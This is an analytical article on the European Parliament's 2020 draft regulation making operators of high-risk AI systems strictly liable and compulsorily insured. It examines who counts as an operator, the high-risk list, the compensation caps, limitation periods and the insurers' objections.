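# The European Parliament's 2020 proposal for strict liability of high-risk AI operators

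## Background: who paid for harm caused by AI, and how Parliament took up the question

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the European Union's executive, to propose a law on who pays when an artificial intelligence (AI) system injures someone or damages property. *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), the resolution making this request, included a complete draft regulation in its annex. The draft would have required operators of high-risk AI systems to carry insurance and to compensate victims up to fixed maximum amounts, even if the operator had not been careless. Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), wrote the report behind the resolution. The Commission later chose a different approach, and the draft regulation never became law.

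In 2020, victims of an AI accident could already sue under the national law of the country where the accident happened, and in some cases under an EU directive on defective products. Voss argued that new legislation was needed because these existing rights would help one group of victims very little.

### Fault, strict liability and defective products

A cyclist who looks at a phone, runs a red light and breaks a pedestrian's arm will normally have to pay for the injury, because the cyclist fell short of the standard of care the law expects from people on the road. Lawyers call this fault-based liability, and it is the traditional basis of accident law across Europe. The pedestrian normally has to prove what a careful cyclist would have done, that this cyclist did not do it, and that the lapse caused the injury. If the cyclist was riding carefully, the pedestrian gets no compensation from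 the cyclist.

Now suppose the brakes of a parked car fail even though the owner had them serviced on schedule, and the car rolls into the same pedestrian. In many EU countries the owner still has to pay. This is strict liability, a duty to pay for harm even when the defendant was not careless. The usual justification is that society permits driving even though it will hurt some people, so those who create the risk and benefit from it should pay for the harm it causes.

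*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), a report by the Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, surveyed these rules. It found that from the nineteenth century onwards, legislators often responded to new technology with strict liability, first for trains, then for cars, power lines, pipelines and nuclear plants. Strict liability leaves the victim with much less to prove. Under some motor vehicle laws, it is enough that the car was "in operation" when the accident happened. In exchange, legislators often cap the amount the defendant can owe, partly to keep the risk insurable.

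The presumption of fault is an intermediate rule. Defendants can still avoid liability if they were careful, but they have to prove it. Bulgaria, Estonia, Hungary and Slovakia presume fault in accident cases generally.

The EU had left nearly all liability rules to its member states, and these rules differed even for car accidents. Malta based liability on fault for traffic accidents in general, and Poland did so for collisions. EU law required motorists to have insurance but did not specify when they were liable.

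The main exception was *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, which made producers strictly liable for damage from defective products. Producers included the manufacturer of the finished product, the maker of a defective component or raw material, any company that put its own name or trade mark on the product, and the business that imported it into the European Community. If the victim could not identify the producer, any supplier was treated as the producer unless it named the producer, or its own supplier, within a reasonable time.

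The victim had to prove the damage, the defect, and the causal link between them. If a toaster caught fire and burned its owner's hand, the owner had to show the burn, show that the toaster lacked the safety "which a person is entitled to expect", and show that this defect caused the burn. EUR-Lex's *Defective products*, the EU's official summary, confirms that the victim did not have to prove negligence, so a manufacturer could not escape liability by showing that it had been careful. It could do so by proving that the defect probably arose after the toaster left its hands or, in most member states, that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive covered death, personal injury, and damage to private property above a threshold of 500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro).

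The Product Liability Directive worked reasonably well for simple products such as toasters, but it had two weaknesses when applied to AI. First, it was aimed at producers, so it did not cover a company that merely bought a delivery robot and sent it down the pavement. Second, it assumed that a product was finished when it left the factory. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies doubted whether software counted as a "product", and pointed out that the directive did not cover defects introduced by later updates because it was built around the moment of first sale. It was also unclear whether an unpredictable decision by a self-learning system was a defect.

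### The bystander with nobody to sue

In *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, his draft report for Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, Voss (2020) left claims against producers to the 1985 directive. He left claims against hackers to ordinary fault-based law, since breaking into someone else's system is normally a wrongful act in itself. He saw a "legal gap" in the liability of people who put AI systems to use, whom he called deployers and the adopted text calls operators.

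Voss reasoned that the deployer decides to use the system, has most of the control over its risks and takes the benefit. A patient who undergoes robotic surgery has usually agreed to it and has a contract to rely on. Someone crossing a public square has no contract with the deployer, has not agreed to the risk, and may not even know that an AI system is operating there. If it injures that person, they can claim against the deployer only by proving fault, which will be difficult. Voss concluded that such people had almost no chance of compensation.

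Parliament thought fault would be hard to prove because AI systems can be complex, opaque, connected, vulnerable to attack, modified through updates, self-learning and autonomous, and because many parties are involved. Opacity may prevent a victim from finding out which code, input or data led to the harm. The experts gave the example of a smoke detector that stays silent during a fire. An inspector can see bad wiring, but if the fault lies in the firmware, someone has to analyse the code and check how it works with the hardware. The victim must pay for that analysis before knowing whether the claim has merit.

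Connectivity and the number of parties involved also make it harder to establish who is liable. When a self-driving car hits a tree, the cause may be a poor design, the car's misreading of correct data, false data it received, a faulty software update, or the owner's failure to install an update that would have prevented the crash. Each explanation points to a different defendant. The operator can also argue that the system acted autonomously, so the harm was outside the operator's control. And since few settled standards existed for how such systems should behave, a court might struggle to say what a careful operator would have done differently.

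The argument is sound, but the gap in the law was narrower than Voss's examples suggest. In the EPP Group's press statement *Strict liability rules for high-risk Artificial Intelligence systems* (2020), he spoke of self-driving cars and parcel drones that endanger "an unpredictable number of innocent people". However, the experts thought that in countries with strict liability for motor vehicles, it would most likely cover self-driving cars already. When Germany adapted its traffic law to automation, it deliberately left its rule on vehicle keepers unchanged. The experts gave a better example, in which a robot carrying heavy parts inside a factory leaves its path because of a sensor malfunction, drives out of the building and runs into a passer-by. Motor vehicle law may not apply, the passer-by has no contract with the factory, and perhaps nobody there did anything wrong.

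Voss cited no decided case in which a victim had gone uncompensated for these reasons. The European Parliament acknowledged that highly autonomous systems were still very rare and that the discussion was mostly about the future. It also said that the existing liability regimes worked well and needed only specific adjustments.

A more radical answer was to make the machine itself liable. In February 2017 Parliament had asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots, possibly a form of "electronic personality". The idea was highly controversial, and the experts rejected it on practical grounds. A self-driving car held liable for its own accidents could pay victims only if somebody gave it money or bought insurance for it. If the money ran out, victims would seek compensation from the people behind the car, and if there was always enough, making the car the defendant would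 have changed little.

Voss dismissed the whole discussion as "obsolete", and Parliament now agreed that AI systems did not need legal personality. Its members reasoned that harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system; Voss's draft had said "always". Even where no one can trace a harmful act to a particular human decision, the law can make those who create, maintain or control the risk pay for the harm.

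### From robots to a draft regulation, 2017–2020

Parliament first requested legislation on this subject in its resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics. The resolution suggested electronic personality, compulsory insurance and compensation funds for robots. In March 2018 the Commission set up the expert group, whose sixteen-member "New Technologies" formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. Its report came out on 21 November 2019.

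The experts recommended strict liability for operators only where a technology could cause significant harm, comparable to the risks already subject to strict liability, and typically only where it operated outside private settings. They did not consider novelty alone a sufficient reason. They had in mind objects of a certain weight moving at a certain speed among the public, such as vehicles, drones, and delivery or cleaning robots. Smart home appliances would typically not qualify, and a surgical or industrial robot fixed in one place might not either, because it endangers few people and those people usually have other protection.

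The experts debated at length whether it would be better to hold the producer liable. As machines take over from drivers, technical failure will cause more of the accidents, and the producer can often prevent such failures at the lowest cost. But the owner or user still chooses when, where and why to run the machine. Owners would also still pay for insurance if producers were liable, because producers would add the cost to the price. The experts chose the "operator", meaning the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. That could be the person using it or the company supplying continuous updates and support. Where there were both, the experts said strict liability should fall on whichever had more control.

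The experts were more cautious about insurance than Parliament would turn out to be. They wrote that compulsory cover becomes more suitable as potential harm grows more frequent or severe and as operators become less able to pay victims themselves, but that legislators should not attach it automatically to an activity. Insurers price risks from past claims, and a new technology has none. If the law requires a policy that no insurer will sell, it effectively bans the technology. The experts suggested liability caps or other forms of financial security as partial remedies. Where insurance was compulsory, they also wanted a compensation fund for victims of uninsured or unidentified machines.

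On 19 February 2020, the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out policy ideas ahead of legislation, and a report on the safety and liability implications of AI, the Internet of Things and robotics. Neither was a legislative proposal. Voss included one element of the White Paper, a voluntary certification scheme, in his draft. A deployer who chose a certified system would have been presumed to have taken care in choosing it.

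Voss's draft is dated 4 May 2020, and he presented it to the Legal Affairs Committee on 12 May. The other six political groups each named a member to follow its progress, and the committees on the internal market and on transport gave opinions. Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's procedural records, lists 588 amendments. After the groups agreed on compromises, the committee approved the text on 1 October together with two companion reports, one on AI ethics and one on intellectual property (Petitjean, *European Parliament Committee on Legal Affairs adopts draft reports on artificial intelligence*). The full Parliament debated the report on 19 October and adopted it the next day by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

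### What Parliament could ask for, and what it could not do

The vote produced only a request to the Commission, although a majority of that size would settle the matter in most national parliaments. Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated text, European Union, 2016) allows Parliament, by a majority of all its members and not just of those voting, to ask the Commission for "any appropriate proposal" where it considers that the EU needs to legislate. If the Commission submits no proposal, "it shall inform the European Parliament of the reasons."

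The article does not prevent Parliament from attaching a full draft, and in 2020 it attached one with recitals, numbered articles and an annex. The draft had political weight but no legal force. Outside a few special areas, such as the rules on Parliament's own composition and the election of its members, the right to propose EU legislation belongs almost entirely to the Commission. The Commission could have copied Parliament's text, rewritten it, proposed something quite different, or declined and explained why. Even an exact copy would then have needed approval from both Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

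In the European Parliament's *Parliament’s right of initiative* (2022), members complained that most such requests made between 2011 and 2019 had led to no appropriate proposal, and that the Commission generally missed its deadlines for replying. They expected the Commission to honour its commitment to answer future requests with a legislative initiative.

Voss had better prospects than most because the Commission already wanted to act. According to Agence Europe's *Parliament supports a mandatory liability regime for high-risk artificial intelligence systems*, the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, confirmed at an online seminar on 14 October 2020, six days before the vote, that the Commission intended to legislate on AI as early as the following year. However, he singled out the idea of requiring documentation or a test before an AI product reached the market. Such a rule is meant to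 prevent accidents and doesn't settle who pays when one happens.

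## Who would have been liable, and for which systems

Suppose a supermarket's delivery robot swerves on the pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. One company built the robot, and another supplies its maps, software updates and remote support. Under the draft regulation, a court would have asked who operated the robot, whether it was on the high-risk list, and whether the operator had a defence.

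### Operators and producers

The European Parliament's adopted text defines two kinds of operator. The supermarket is a frontend operator, because it exercises "a degree of control" over the risk of running the robots and benefits from them. The company that supplies the maps and updates is a backend operator, because it continuously defines the technology's features and provides data and essential support. Article 3 defines control broadly, as any action that influences how the system runs and so how far it endangers other people. Customers who only take their groceries out of the robot are users. Under recital 11 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), they would face at most a fault-based claim, and only for gross negligence or intent.

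Under the original plan, the pedestrian would have had no such claim against the backend operator. The *Draft report with recommendations to the Commission on a Civil liability regime* (Voss, 2020) covered only the "deployer". It classed backend operators as producers and left them to product liability law, so the pedestrian would have had to prove a defect. That claim might also have failed, because a supplier of maps and remote support may not meet the 1985 Product Liability Directive's definition of a producer.

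Members of the Legal Affairs Committee broadened the draft to cover backend operators. Parltrack's *81 Amendments of Javier NART related to 2020/2014(INL)* shows that Nart, a Spanish member of the liberal Renew Europe group, proposed much of the wording on operators and control that Parliament adopted. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst writes in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that she developed the distinction between frontend and backend operators and that the expert group's 2019 report had already included it. The committee's final report (European Parliament, 2020) still contained Voss's old explanatory statement, according to which the regulation did not cover backend operators.

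Some operators also make the product. Article 11 settles which law applies to them.

| Operator who is also the producer | Law that applies |
|---|---|
| Frontend operator | Draft regulation |
| Backend operator | 1985 Product Liability Directive |
| Only operator | Draft regulation |

The proposal produces odd results because a company's liability can depend on whether it runs its cars or sells them. A company that builds, updates and runs its own fleet of self-driving taxis is the only operator, so it would be strictly liable if the cars were on the high-risk list. If it sells the same cars to private owners and keeps updating them, it is both a backend operator and a producer. Someone hit by one of those cars would have a strict liability claim against the owner, but would have to prove a defect to recover from the company that wrote the software.

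Parliament also made two conflicting requests. In paragraph 8 of the resolution, it asked the Commission to widen the Product Liability Directive so that "producer" included backend operators. But Article 3 of the proposed regulation excluded backend operators if the directive already covered them. If the Commission had granted both requests, most backend operators would not have been covered by the regulation.

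### The high-risk list

Article 3(c) defines high risk as a significant potential for an autonomously operating system to cause harm in a way that is "random" and worse than people could reasonably expect. Whether the potential is significant depends on how severe and how likely the harm is, how far the system makes its own decisions, and how and where people use it. Voss had written "random and impossible to predict in advance", which was an awkward test because the owner of a large fleet of robots may be able to predict quite accurately how many people they will hit each year, but not which people.

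Recital 13 suggests that "random" refers to who gets hurt. It contrasts people on a public square or in a neighbouring house, whom nobody can identify when the system starts, with a surgical patient or visitors to a sales demonstration in a small shop. A surgical robot can kill, but it endangers a known patient who has usually agreed to its use. However, the articles contain no exception for consent, and recital 13 mentions danger to "the user or the public", whereas Voss had mentioned only the public. The Commission would therefore have had some room to treat surgical robots as high-risk.

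Under Article 4(2), the annex would have listed every high-risk system and the critical sectors where they are used, so courts would not have had to apply this definition themselves. The definition would have guided the Commission when it amended the list. The Commission would have reviewed the annex at least every six months, with advice from a committee of national experts, businesses, consumer groups and researchers. It could have added or removed systems by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that Parliament or the Council can block within two months. It would have changed the critical sectors only once a year, to give businesses some stability.

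Voss's draft annex had five entries:

- drones
- vehicles at automation levels 4 and 5, which do not need a human ready to take over
- autonomous traffic management systems
- autonomous robots
- autonomous cleaning devices for public places

According to a footnote, the entries were meant to be as detailed as the EU's rules on vehicle approval. The entry "autonomous robots" was much less specific. Voss assigned it to the "assistance" sector, but that could include both a cat-sized companion robot and a 200-kilogram robot porter in a hospital.

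The annex to the adopted text consists only of "[...]", so Parliament asked for strict liability without naming any system to which it would apply. The committee's report has the heading "Annex" with nothing underneath. Its explanatory statement gives no reason for the omission, though it repeats Voss's assurance that the annex lists high-risk systems exhaustively. Wendehorst reports that the draft list had met heavy resistance because of its inconsistencies. She suggests that members may have found it too hard to agree on a better one, and that it seemed sensible to wait for the list in the forthcoming AI Act, the EU's law on AI safety.

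The AI Act's list would have been a poor substitute because the Act uses "high-risk" for a different purpose, to determine which systems must meet safety requirements. Most of the duties fall on the companies that provide those systems. In the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act, which Wendehorst analysed, the list of stand-alone systems consisted almost entirely of those that posed risks to fundamental rights, such as software for recruitment, education or border control. Motor vehicles were largely outside the proposal because they have their own safety legislation. The proposal therefore classed recruitment software as high-risk but not self-driving cars, roughly the reverse of what Voss had in mind.

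Wendehorst also pointed out that a small robot vacuum cleaner might count as high-risk under the AI Act simply because its safety software needed outside certification. If that classification automatically brought strict liability, millions of businesses would have to insure a machine that rarely injures anyone.

### Strict liability and presumed fault

If the delivery robot were on the list, the pedestrian would have to prove the injury and show that the robot caused it. Under Article 4, the operators could not avoid liability by showing that they had taken every precaution or that the robot had acted autonomously. They would not be liable in a case of force majeure, which the draft does not define but which usually means an outside event that nobody could have foreseen or prevented. Article 4 has no separate defence for hacking, so if someone hijacked the robot, the supermarket would probably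 have to pay unless a court accepted the attack as force majeure.

For systems that are not on the list, Article 8 keeps fault-based liability but presumes that the operator was at fault. Apart from force majeure, the operator has two defences:

- The system started without the operator's knowledge, although the operator had taken all reasonable and necessary measures to prevent this.
- The operator showed due diligence by choosing a suitable system, putting it into operation properly, monitoring it, and regularly installing all available updates.

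Recital 18 makes due diligence somewhat easier to prove. An operator who regularly monitored the system and told the manufacturer about possible irregularities would be presumed to have operated it carefully, and an operator who installed every update would be presumed to have maintained it carefully.

Parliament tightened the due diligence defence by requiring the operator to perform "all" the listed actions. Wendehorst thought this might be unreasonably strict. If the owner of a smart lawnmower skipped an update that only changed the menu language, and the mower later injured a neighbour, a literal reading of Article 8 would deny the owner the defence even though the update had nothing to do with the accident. She also objected that the rule applied to consumers, who would face risks they had hardly ever borne under national law.

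Recital 18 offers a partial answer, since it calls for lighter duties for consumers than for professionals. Wendehorst accepted that the recital also allows a more lenient reading, in which the listed steps are just one convenient way of proving care. But Article 8 makes no such allowance, and courts would start with the article.

An even harsher rule applies when a third party tampers with an unlisted system and causes harm. The operator has to pay if the culprit is untraceable or has no money. Article 8(3) does not limit this to careless operators, so it amounts to strict liability inside the fault-based rules. Evelyne Gebhardt, a German social democrat who followed the file for her group, tried to add the words "if at fault", according to Parltrack's *Activities of Evelyne GEBHARDT related to 2020/2014(INL)*. The adopted text does not include them.

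The committee's changes also benefited victims. Voss's draft would have required producers to cooperate only with deployers, to help them prove that they had not been at fault. Under the adopted Article 8(4), producers would also have had to cooperate with the injured person and provide information, as far as the significance of the claim justified it.

In paragraph 21 of the resolution, Parliament called for strict liability even for a system not on the list, if nobody had yet assessed it and it caused repeated incidents with serious harm. If the Commission then added it to the list, the listing would apply retroactively from the first proven incident. No article in the draft regulation provides for this. Article 4 imposes strict liability only for listed systems, and amendments to the list take effect six months after adoption. Recital 22 suggests only that special compensation funds could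 help victims of systems not yet classified as high-risk. A court could not have used paragraph 21 to fill the gap, because that paragraph is part of the resolution, not the proposed law.

### Shared blame and recourse

If the pedestrian had stepped in front of the robot while looking at a phone, Article 10 would have reduced the compensation accordingly. Voss's draft released the deployer from liability when the victim was "solely or predominantly" accountable, and the committee's report kept that rule. Under the adopted text, the operator would have escaped liability only if the victim was solely to blame. A pedestrian who was 70 per cent responsible would therefore have recovered 30 per cent of the loss instead of nothing. Operators could have used the robot's data to prove the victim's share of the blame, subject to data protection law, and Parliament gave victims the right to use the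 same data.

Operators are jointly and severally liable under Article 11, so the pedestrian can claim the whole amount from any of them. Suppose the injury costs €100,000 and the pedestrian collects all of it from the supermarket. Once the supermarket has paid in full, Article 12 allows it to recover a share from the backend operator. Voss proposed equal shares by default, but in the adopted text the shares depend on how much control each operator had over the risk. A backend operator with 60 per cent of the control would owe €60,000. If it were insolvent, the supermarket would bear that loss.

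After compensating the victim, the supermarket can also seek reimbursement from the manufacturer under product liability law if the robot was defective. The supermarket, rather than the victim, then has the difficult job of proving the defect.

### Did Parliament choose the right defendant and the right trigger?

Gebhardt thought Voss had chosen the wrong defendant. In her view, the backend operator actually controls the risk, because it keeps defining how the technology works. She proposed a two-step rule for all AI systems. The frontend operator would be liable only for fault, and would be presumed to have taken care if it had installed all available updates. If nobody could establish that the frontend operator was at fault, the backend operator would be strictly liable.

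Her proposal would have put more pressure on the companies that can fix the software, but the pedestrian might have to argue over the supermarket's conduct before making progress with a claim against the backend operator. Nart, like the expert group before him, suggested making whichever operator had the most control strictly liable, but the victim would then have to work out which operator that was. Parliament's joint liability would have avoided both problems.

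Strict liability for operators does less to prevent accidents. A supermarket held liable for its robot can recover the cost from a backend operator that is not a producer, but it can recover from the manufacturer only by proving a defect. If the robot's original software fails in a way that nobody can explain, the supermarket may have to pay the damages itself, although it can do little about the code.

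Studies for Parliament have also favoured a single defendant. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (European Parliament, 2020), which Andrea Bertolini wrote for the Legal Affairs Committee, recommended technology-specific rules and strict liability for the party best able to control and manage the risk. A later study of the same title for the same committee (Bertolini, 2025) again supported strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator.

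Gebhardt also opposed the high-risk list. She argued that by the time someone claims compensation, the harm has happened, and a supposedly low-risk system may have caused it. Users' protection would depend on a classification they cannot judge. This objection is fair from the victim's side, but Parliament tied strict liability to compulsory insurance, and operators and insurers need to know in advance which systems require a policy. Victims of unlisted systems would also have benefited from the presumption of fault.

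The more practical worry is that a dangerous robot that appeared just after one six-monthly review could have operated for about a year before strict liability applied, even if the Commission had acted at the next review. To reduce this delay, Parliament wanted the Commission to start classifying products during their safety assessment, before they reached the market. Wendehorst accepted the idea of a list but wanted one written specifically for liability, which could include large cleaning or lawnmowing robots in public spaces and leave out small vacuum cleaners and toys.

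Her more fundamental criticism was that strict liability should not depend on whether a machine uses AI. If a machine is heavy and fast enough to justify strict liability in public places, it normally does so whether a computer or a person is steering. Under Parliament's draft, a pedestrian hit by an autonomous street sweeper could have claimed compensation without proving fault, while someone hit by an identical sweeper with a driver might have had to prove that the driver was careless. This is hard to reconcile with Parliament's principle that people should have the same protection whether or not AI caused the harm.

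Voss could have replied that autonomy makes fault hard to prove. If a human cleaner knocks someone over, the cleaner or the employer is usually liable for the cleaner's fault, but if a cleaning robot does it, perhaps nobody is liable. Wendehorst recognised this gap but proposed a different remedy: businesses would answer for their AI systems much as they answer for their employees. They would pay if the system fell short of the standard people could reasonably expect for the task.

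Her division is more convincing. Difficulty of proof is a good reason to relieve victims of having to prove fault, and Article 8 already did that. Making a careful operator pay needs a further justification, which is the danger of the machine. However, a general rule for dangerous machines would have taken the EU much further into national accident law than a regulation limited to AI.

The European Parliament's research service also estimated the economic benefits in an added value assessment by Tatjana Evas, released on 25 September 2020, less than a week before the committee vote. According to the summary in *EPRS's New Study on Civil Liability Regime for AI*, EU action on liability could add €54.8 billion to the EU economy by 2030 through more research and development in AI, or about €498.3 billion if broader impacts are counted.

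The larger figure is nine times the smaller one, so most of the projected benefit depends on which broader impacts the assessment counts and how it values them. Even the smaller figure depends on the assumption that EU action on liability would lead companies to do more research. Both figures concern EU action on liability in general, so they are little help in choosing between operators and producers or between strict liability and presumed fault. Parliament called for a proper impact assessment before any legislation.

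## How much operators would have paid, and the duty to insure

Parliament changed the compensation caps between Voss's draft and the final vote, and its changes to the surrounding wording left the size of the caps uncertain.

### The caps

Voss's draft for the European Parliament capped compensation at €10 million for death and injury and €2 million for property damage. Each cap applied to the combined compensation of everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system. If the victims' losses exceeded the cap, Article 5(2) reduced every award by the same proportion.

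The text that the European Parliament adopted lowers the limits to €2 million and €1 million. But it also seems to let each victim recover up to €2 million, because Article 5(1) now refers to the death or injury of "an affected person" and no longer to a total for "one or several persons". However, Parliament left Article 5(2) unchanged, so awards would still shrink if together they exceeded the "maximum total amounts" in paragraph 1, even though that paragraph no longer contains any totals.

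Suppose an automated shuttle crashes and injures 12 people, each of whom loses €1.5 million in earnings and medical costs. Their losses come to €18 million.

| Text | Cap for injuries | Each victim receives | Operator pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss's draft | €10 million for the accident | about €833,000 | €10 million |
| Adopted text, if the cap is per person | €2 million per victim | €1.5 million | €18 million |
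| Adopted text, if the cap is a total | €2 million for the accident | about €167,000 | €2 million |

Recital 16 supports reading the cap as a limit per person. It says the ceiling is much lower than that in the 1985 Product Liability Directive because the regulation concerns harm to "a single person" from a single operation, whereas one defect can affect a whole product line. (The directive let member states cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items at no less than 70 million ECU.) The matching recital in Voss's draft mentioned a single operation but not a single person, so the addition was probably deliberate. Just before the committee vote, Agence Europe also described the €2 million as the limit for harm to "an individual".

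Recital 22 suggests instead that the cap covers all victims of an accident together. It encourages member states to set up temporary funds for events with "collective damages" that far exceed the maximum amounts. If the cap applied to each person separately, a large number of victims would not by itself push the damages over the limit. The per-person reading also leaves Article 5(2) without effect, and courts are reluctant to treat a provision as meaningless. It is still the better reading, because it fits both the new wording of Article 5(1) and the recital that explains the figures, while Article 5(2) looks like a leftover from the draft. But an operator could not have been sure that a court would agree.

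If the cap is a total, an insurer would pay at most €2 million for injuries from one accident. If it is per person, a shuttle that injures 50 people could cost the insurer up to €100 million, and the maximum would rise with each additional person injured. The draft does not define "operation" either. If a faulty update made 30 shuttles crash on the same morning, the insurer would not know its maximum cost under a total cap until a court decided whether that was one operation or 30.

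### Which losses counted, and for how long

Under Article 6, an injured person could recover medical costs, lost earnings, and the cost of any medically certified increase in needs, such as home care. If the victim died, the operator would owe funeral costs, as well as medical costs and lost earnings up to the death. It would also have to support anyone the victim had a legal duty to maintain, for as long as a person of the victim's age could expect to live. A child conceived before the accident but born after it would qualify for this support.

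The article does not mention pain and suffering, or the grief of relatives. For systems that are not on the high-risk list, Article 9 leaves the amount of compensation to national law, which in many countries covers pain and suffering. If the operator of an unlisted robot could not rebut the presumption of fault, a person hit by that robot might therefore receive more compensation than someone with the same injuries from a listed one.

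Article 6(2) also almost certainly contains a mistake. It limits compensation for injuries to the amount in Article 5(1)(b), the lower cap for property damage, although Article 5 itself puts injuries under the higher cap. Read literally, Article 6(2) would restrict each surviving shuttle victim to €1 million, while the family of someone who died could claim up to €2 million. The same cross-reference appears in Voss's draft, and nobody corrected it.

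Voss had excluded non-material harm. He accepted that AI could seriously damage people's personal rights, but thought that existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and data protection dealt with this better. Parliament added "significant immaterial harm that results in a verifiable economic loss", under the €1 million cap. Recital 16 requires considerable detriment, a demonstrable impairment of the victim's personal interests, and a financial loss, which a court could calculate from the victim's average past revenue. If a listed system wrongly identified a freelance designer as a fraudster and her clients left, she could claim the lost income, but if they all stayed, she would get nothing for the humiliation. Parliament had doubts about the addition and asked the Commission to study national laws and assess whether it was needed.

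The draft regulation also excludes claims below €500 for property damage or immaterial harm if the victim has a contract with the operator. A pedestrian whose €300 phone breaks in the shuttle crash could claim for it under the regulation, but a passenger with a ticket would have to rely on the contract. The adopted text puts the figure in square brackets because Parliament wanted the Commission to review such thresholds across EU law.

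The 1985 directive had a broader €500 threshold, which applied whether or not the victim had a contract. The European consumer organisation BEUC called that threshold arbitrary in *Adapting civil liability rules to the new digital technologies* (2022), citing a 2018 Commission report according to which victims in four out of five cases did not claim because their damage fell below the limit. Parliament's version would have excluded fewer people, but BEUC wanted compensation for every loss, whatever its type or value.

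Under Article 7, victims would have had 30 years from the date of the harm to sue for death or injury. For property damage and immaterial harm, the limit would have been 10 years from the damage or 30 years from the operation that caused it, whichever ended first. If a construction robot weakened a wall in 2025 and the wall collapsed in 2050, the owner would have had until 2055 to sue, because the 30-year limit would end before the 10-year limit did in 2060. National rules on pausing or restarting these periods would still have applied.

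These periods help people whose injuries emerge slowly, but they make insurance harder to price. An insurer that covered a robot in 2025 might still face injury claims in the 2050s, and would have to set money aside for them without knowing how courts would by then judge what caused the accident.

### The duty to insure

Article 4(4) requires both kinds of operator to have cover that matches the amounts in Articles 5 and 6. The frontend operator must insure the operation of the system, and the backend operator must have business or product liability insurance for its services. Voss's draft imposed the duty only on the deployer.

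Operators would not have needed a second policy if they already had enough cover. The draft counted only other compulsory insurance, but Parliament also accepted "existing voluntary corporate insurance funds", which it did not define. The shuttle company could probably have relied on its motor insurance if that policy paid as much as the regulation required. If the required amount applied per person, a policy with a fixed limit for each accident might not have been enough.

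Parliament took motor insurance as its model. Its summary of the resolution describes the cover as "similar to that for motor vehicles". The comparison is only partly accurate. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, explain that motor insurance protects victims well because it attaches to the vehicle. Nobody may put a car on the road without a policy. After an accident, the victim can claim directly from the insurer, which must pay even if the driver breached the policy terms. After paying, the insurer tries to recover money from anyone else who contributed to the accident, such as a software developer.

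The draft regulation requires operators to insure but has few provisions to support that duty. It gives victims no direct claim against the insurer, and no fund to compensate them if the operator is uninsured. It does not set a penalty for operating without insurance or say who would check. If an uninsured delivery company went bankrupt after an accident, an injured pedestrian would have a valid claim but perhaps nobody able to pay it.

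Faure and Li also objected to making several parties insure the same activity, because this adds to the cost without giving the victim much more protection. They would have imposed the duty on whoever controls the activity and left the insurer to pursue the others. Bertolini's preference for a single responsible operator would have a similar effect. Recital 22 of the adopted text suggests exploring insurance linked "to the product and not to the responsible person", but Article 4(4) ties it to the responsible person.

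Private individuals could have breached the duty to insure without knowing it. Someone who owned a robot on the high-risk list would have been a frontend operator and would have needed a policy. BEUC quoted Wendehorst's warning that such people would have to follow changes in the law constantly and adjust their insurance, which one can hardly expect of them. An owner who didn't hear that their robot had been added to the list could have ended up without the required cover.

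### Would insurers have sold the policies?

Voss was confident that insurers would offer cover. He acknowledged in his draft that they lacked historical claims data for AI, but pointed out that they were already developing cover for one field after another. If a new kind of insurance was needed, he wrote, the market would "offer a fitting solution". He dismissed the "hypothetical scenarios" that people cited when lobbying for public compensation schemes.

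Parliament was much less confident, and accepted in paragraph 25 of the resolution that missing data and an uncertain future made it difficult for insurers to design suitable products. It expected that a market left to itself would produce one-size-fits-all policies with disproportionately high premiums, and that operators would buy the cheapest policy instead of the best. It wanted the Commission to "work closely with the insurance sector" on data and new models. That is a sensible aim, but Parliament kept the duty to insure and made no exception for operators who could not find a policy.

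Insurers opposed the plan. Insurance Europe (2020), the industry's European trade body, had already argued in August 2020 that strict liability with compulsory insurance for AI "would not work". Two days after Parliament's vote, Madongo (2020), in *EU Insurers Push Back On 'Premature' Mandatory AI Plans*, reported that a European insurance association had criticised the proposal because there was too little data on the technology. Insurers did want the business, and in *New paper outlines European insurance industry positions on liability and artificial intelligence* (2021), Insurance Europe offered products for both producers and users of AI. In its later response to the Commission's own proposal, it called compulsory cover "counter-productive" and asked for contractual freedom, so that insurers could study each technology and decide how to cover it.

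Although insurers have an interest in being free to refuse bad risks, compulsory insurance would also have brought them customers who had no choice but to buy. Their opposition therefore suggests that the lack of data was a real problem.

In the simplest case, a fair premium is the probability of an accident multiplied by its cost. If one delivery robot in 1,000 causes a €500,000 injury each year, the fair annual premium is €500 per robot. If the insurer cannot tell whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in 100, the fair premium could be anywhere from €500 to €5,000, and the insurer will probably add a margin for the uncertainty. Faure and Li also noted that insurers need to know how each customer behaves. Otherwise careful operators pay as much as reckless ones and may stop buying insurance, while those who remain have less reason to prevent accidents.

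### When compulsory cover makes sense

The best argument for compulsory insurance is that some operators cannot pay for all the damage they cause. A start-up with €100,000 in assets loses no more from a €2 million accident than from a €100,000 one, because either would bankrupt it. It therefore has too little reason to prevent the larger accident or insure against it, and the victim bears most of the loss. An insurer liable for the whole sum has a reason to insist on precautions. BEUC also thought mandatory insurance could be a positive step towards compensation.

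Faure and Li accepted this argument but thought Parliament had applied it too broadly. They argued that legislators should require cover only where an activity could cause losses greater than the operator's assets, which is not true of every high-risk activity. Their example was recruitment software, which the Commission's proposed AI Act classed as high-risk although it is unlikely to bankrupt anyone. That example does not fit Parliament's proposal very well, since Voss had in mind heavy machines that can kill people. But the general point holds, because a large car manufacturer that runs its own fleet could pay a €2 million claim without insurance.

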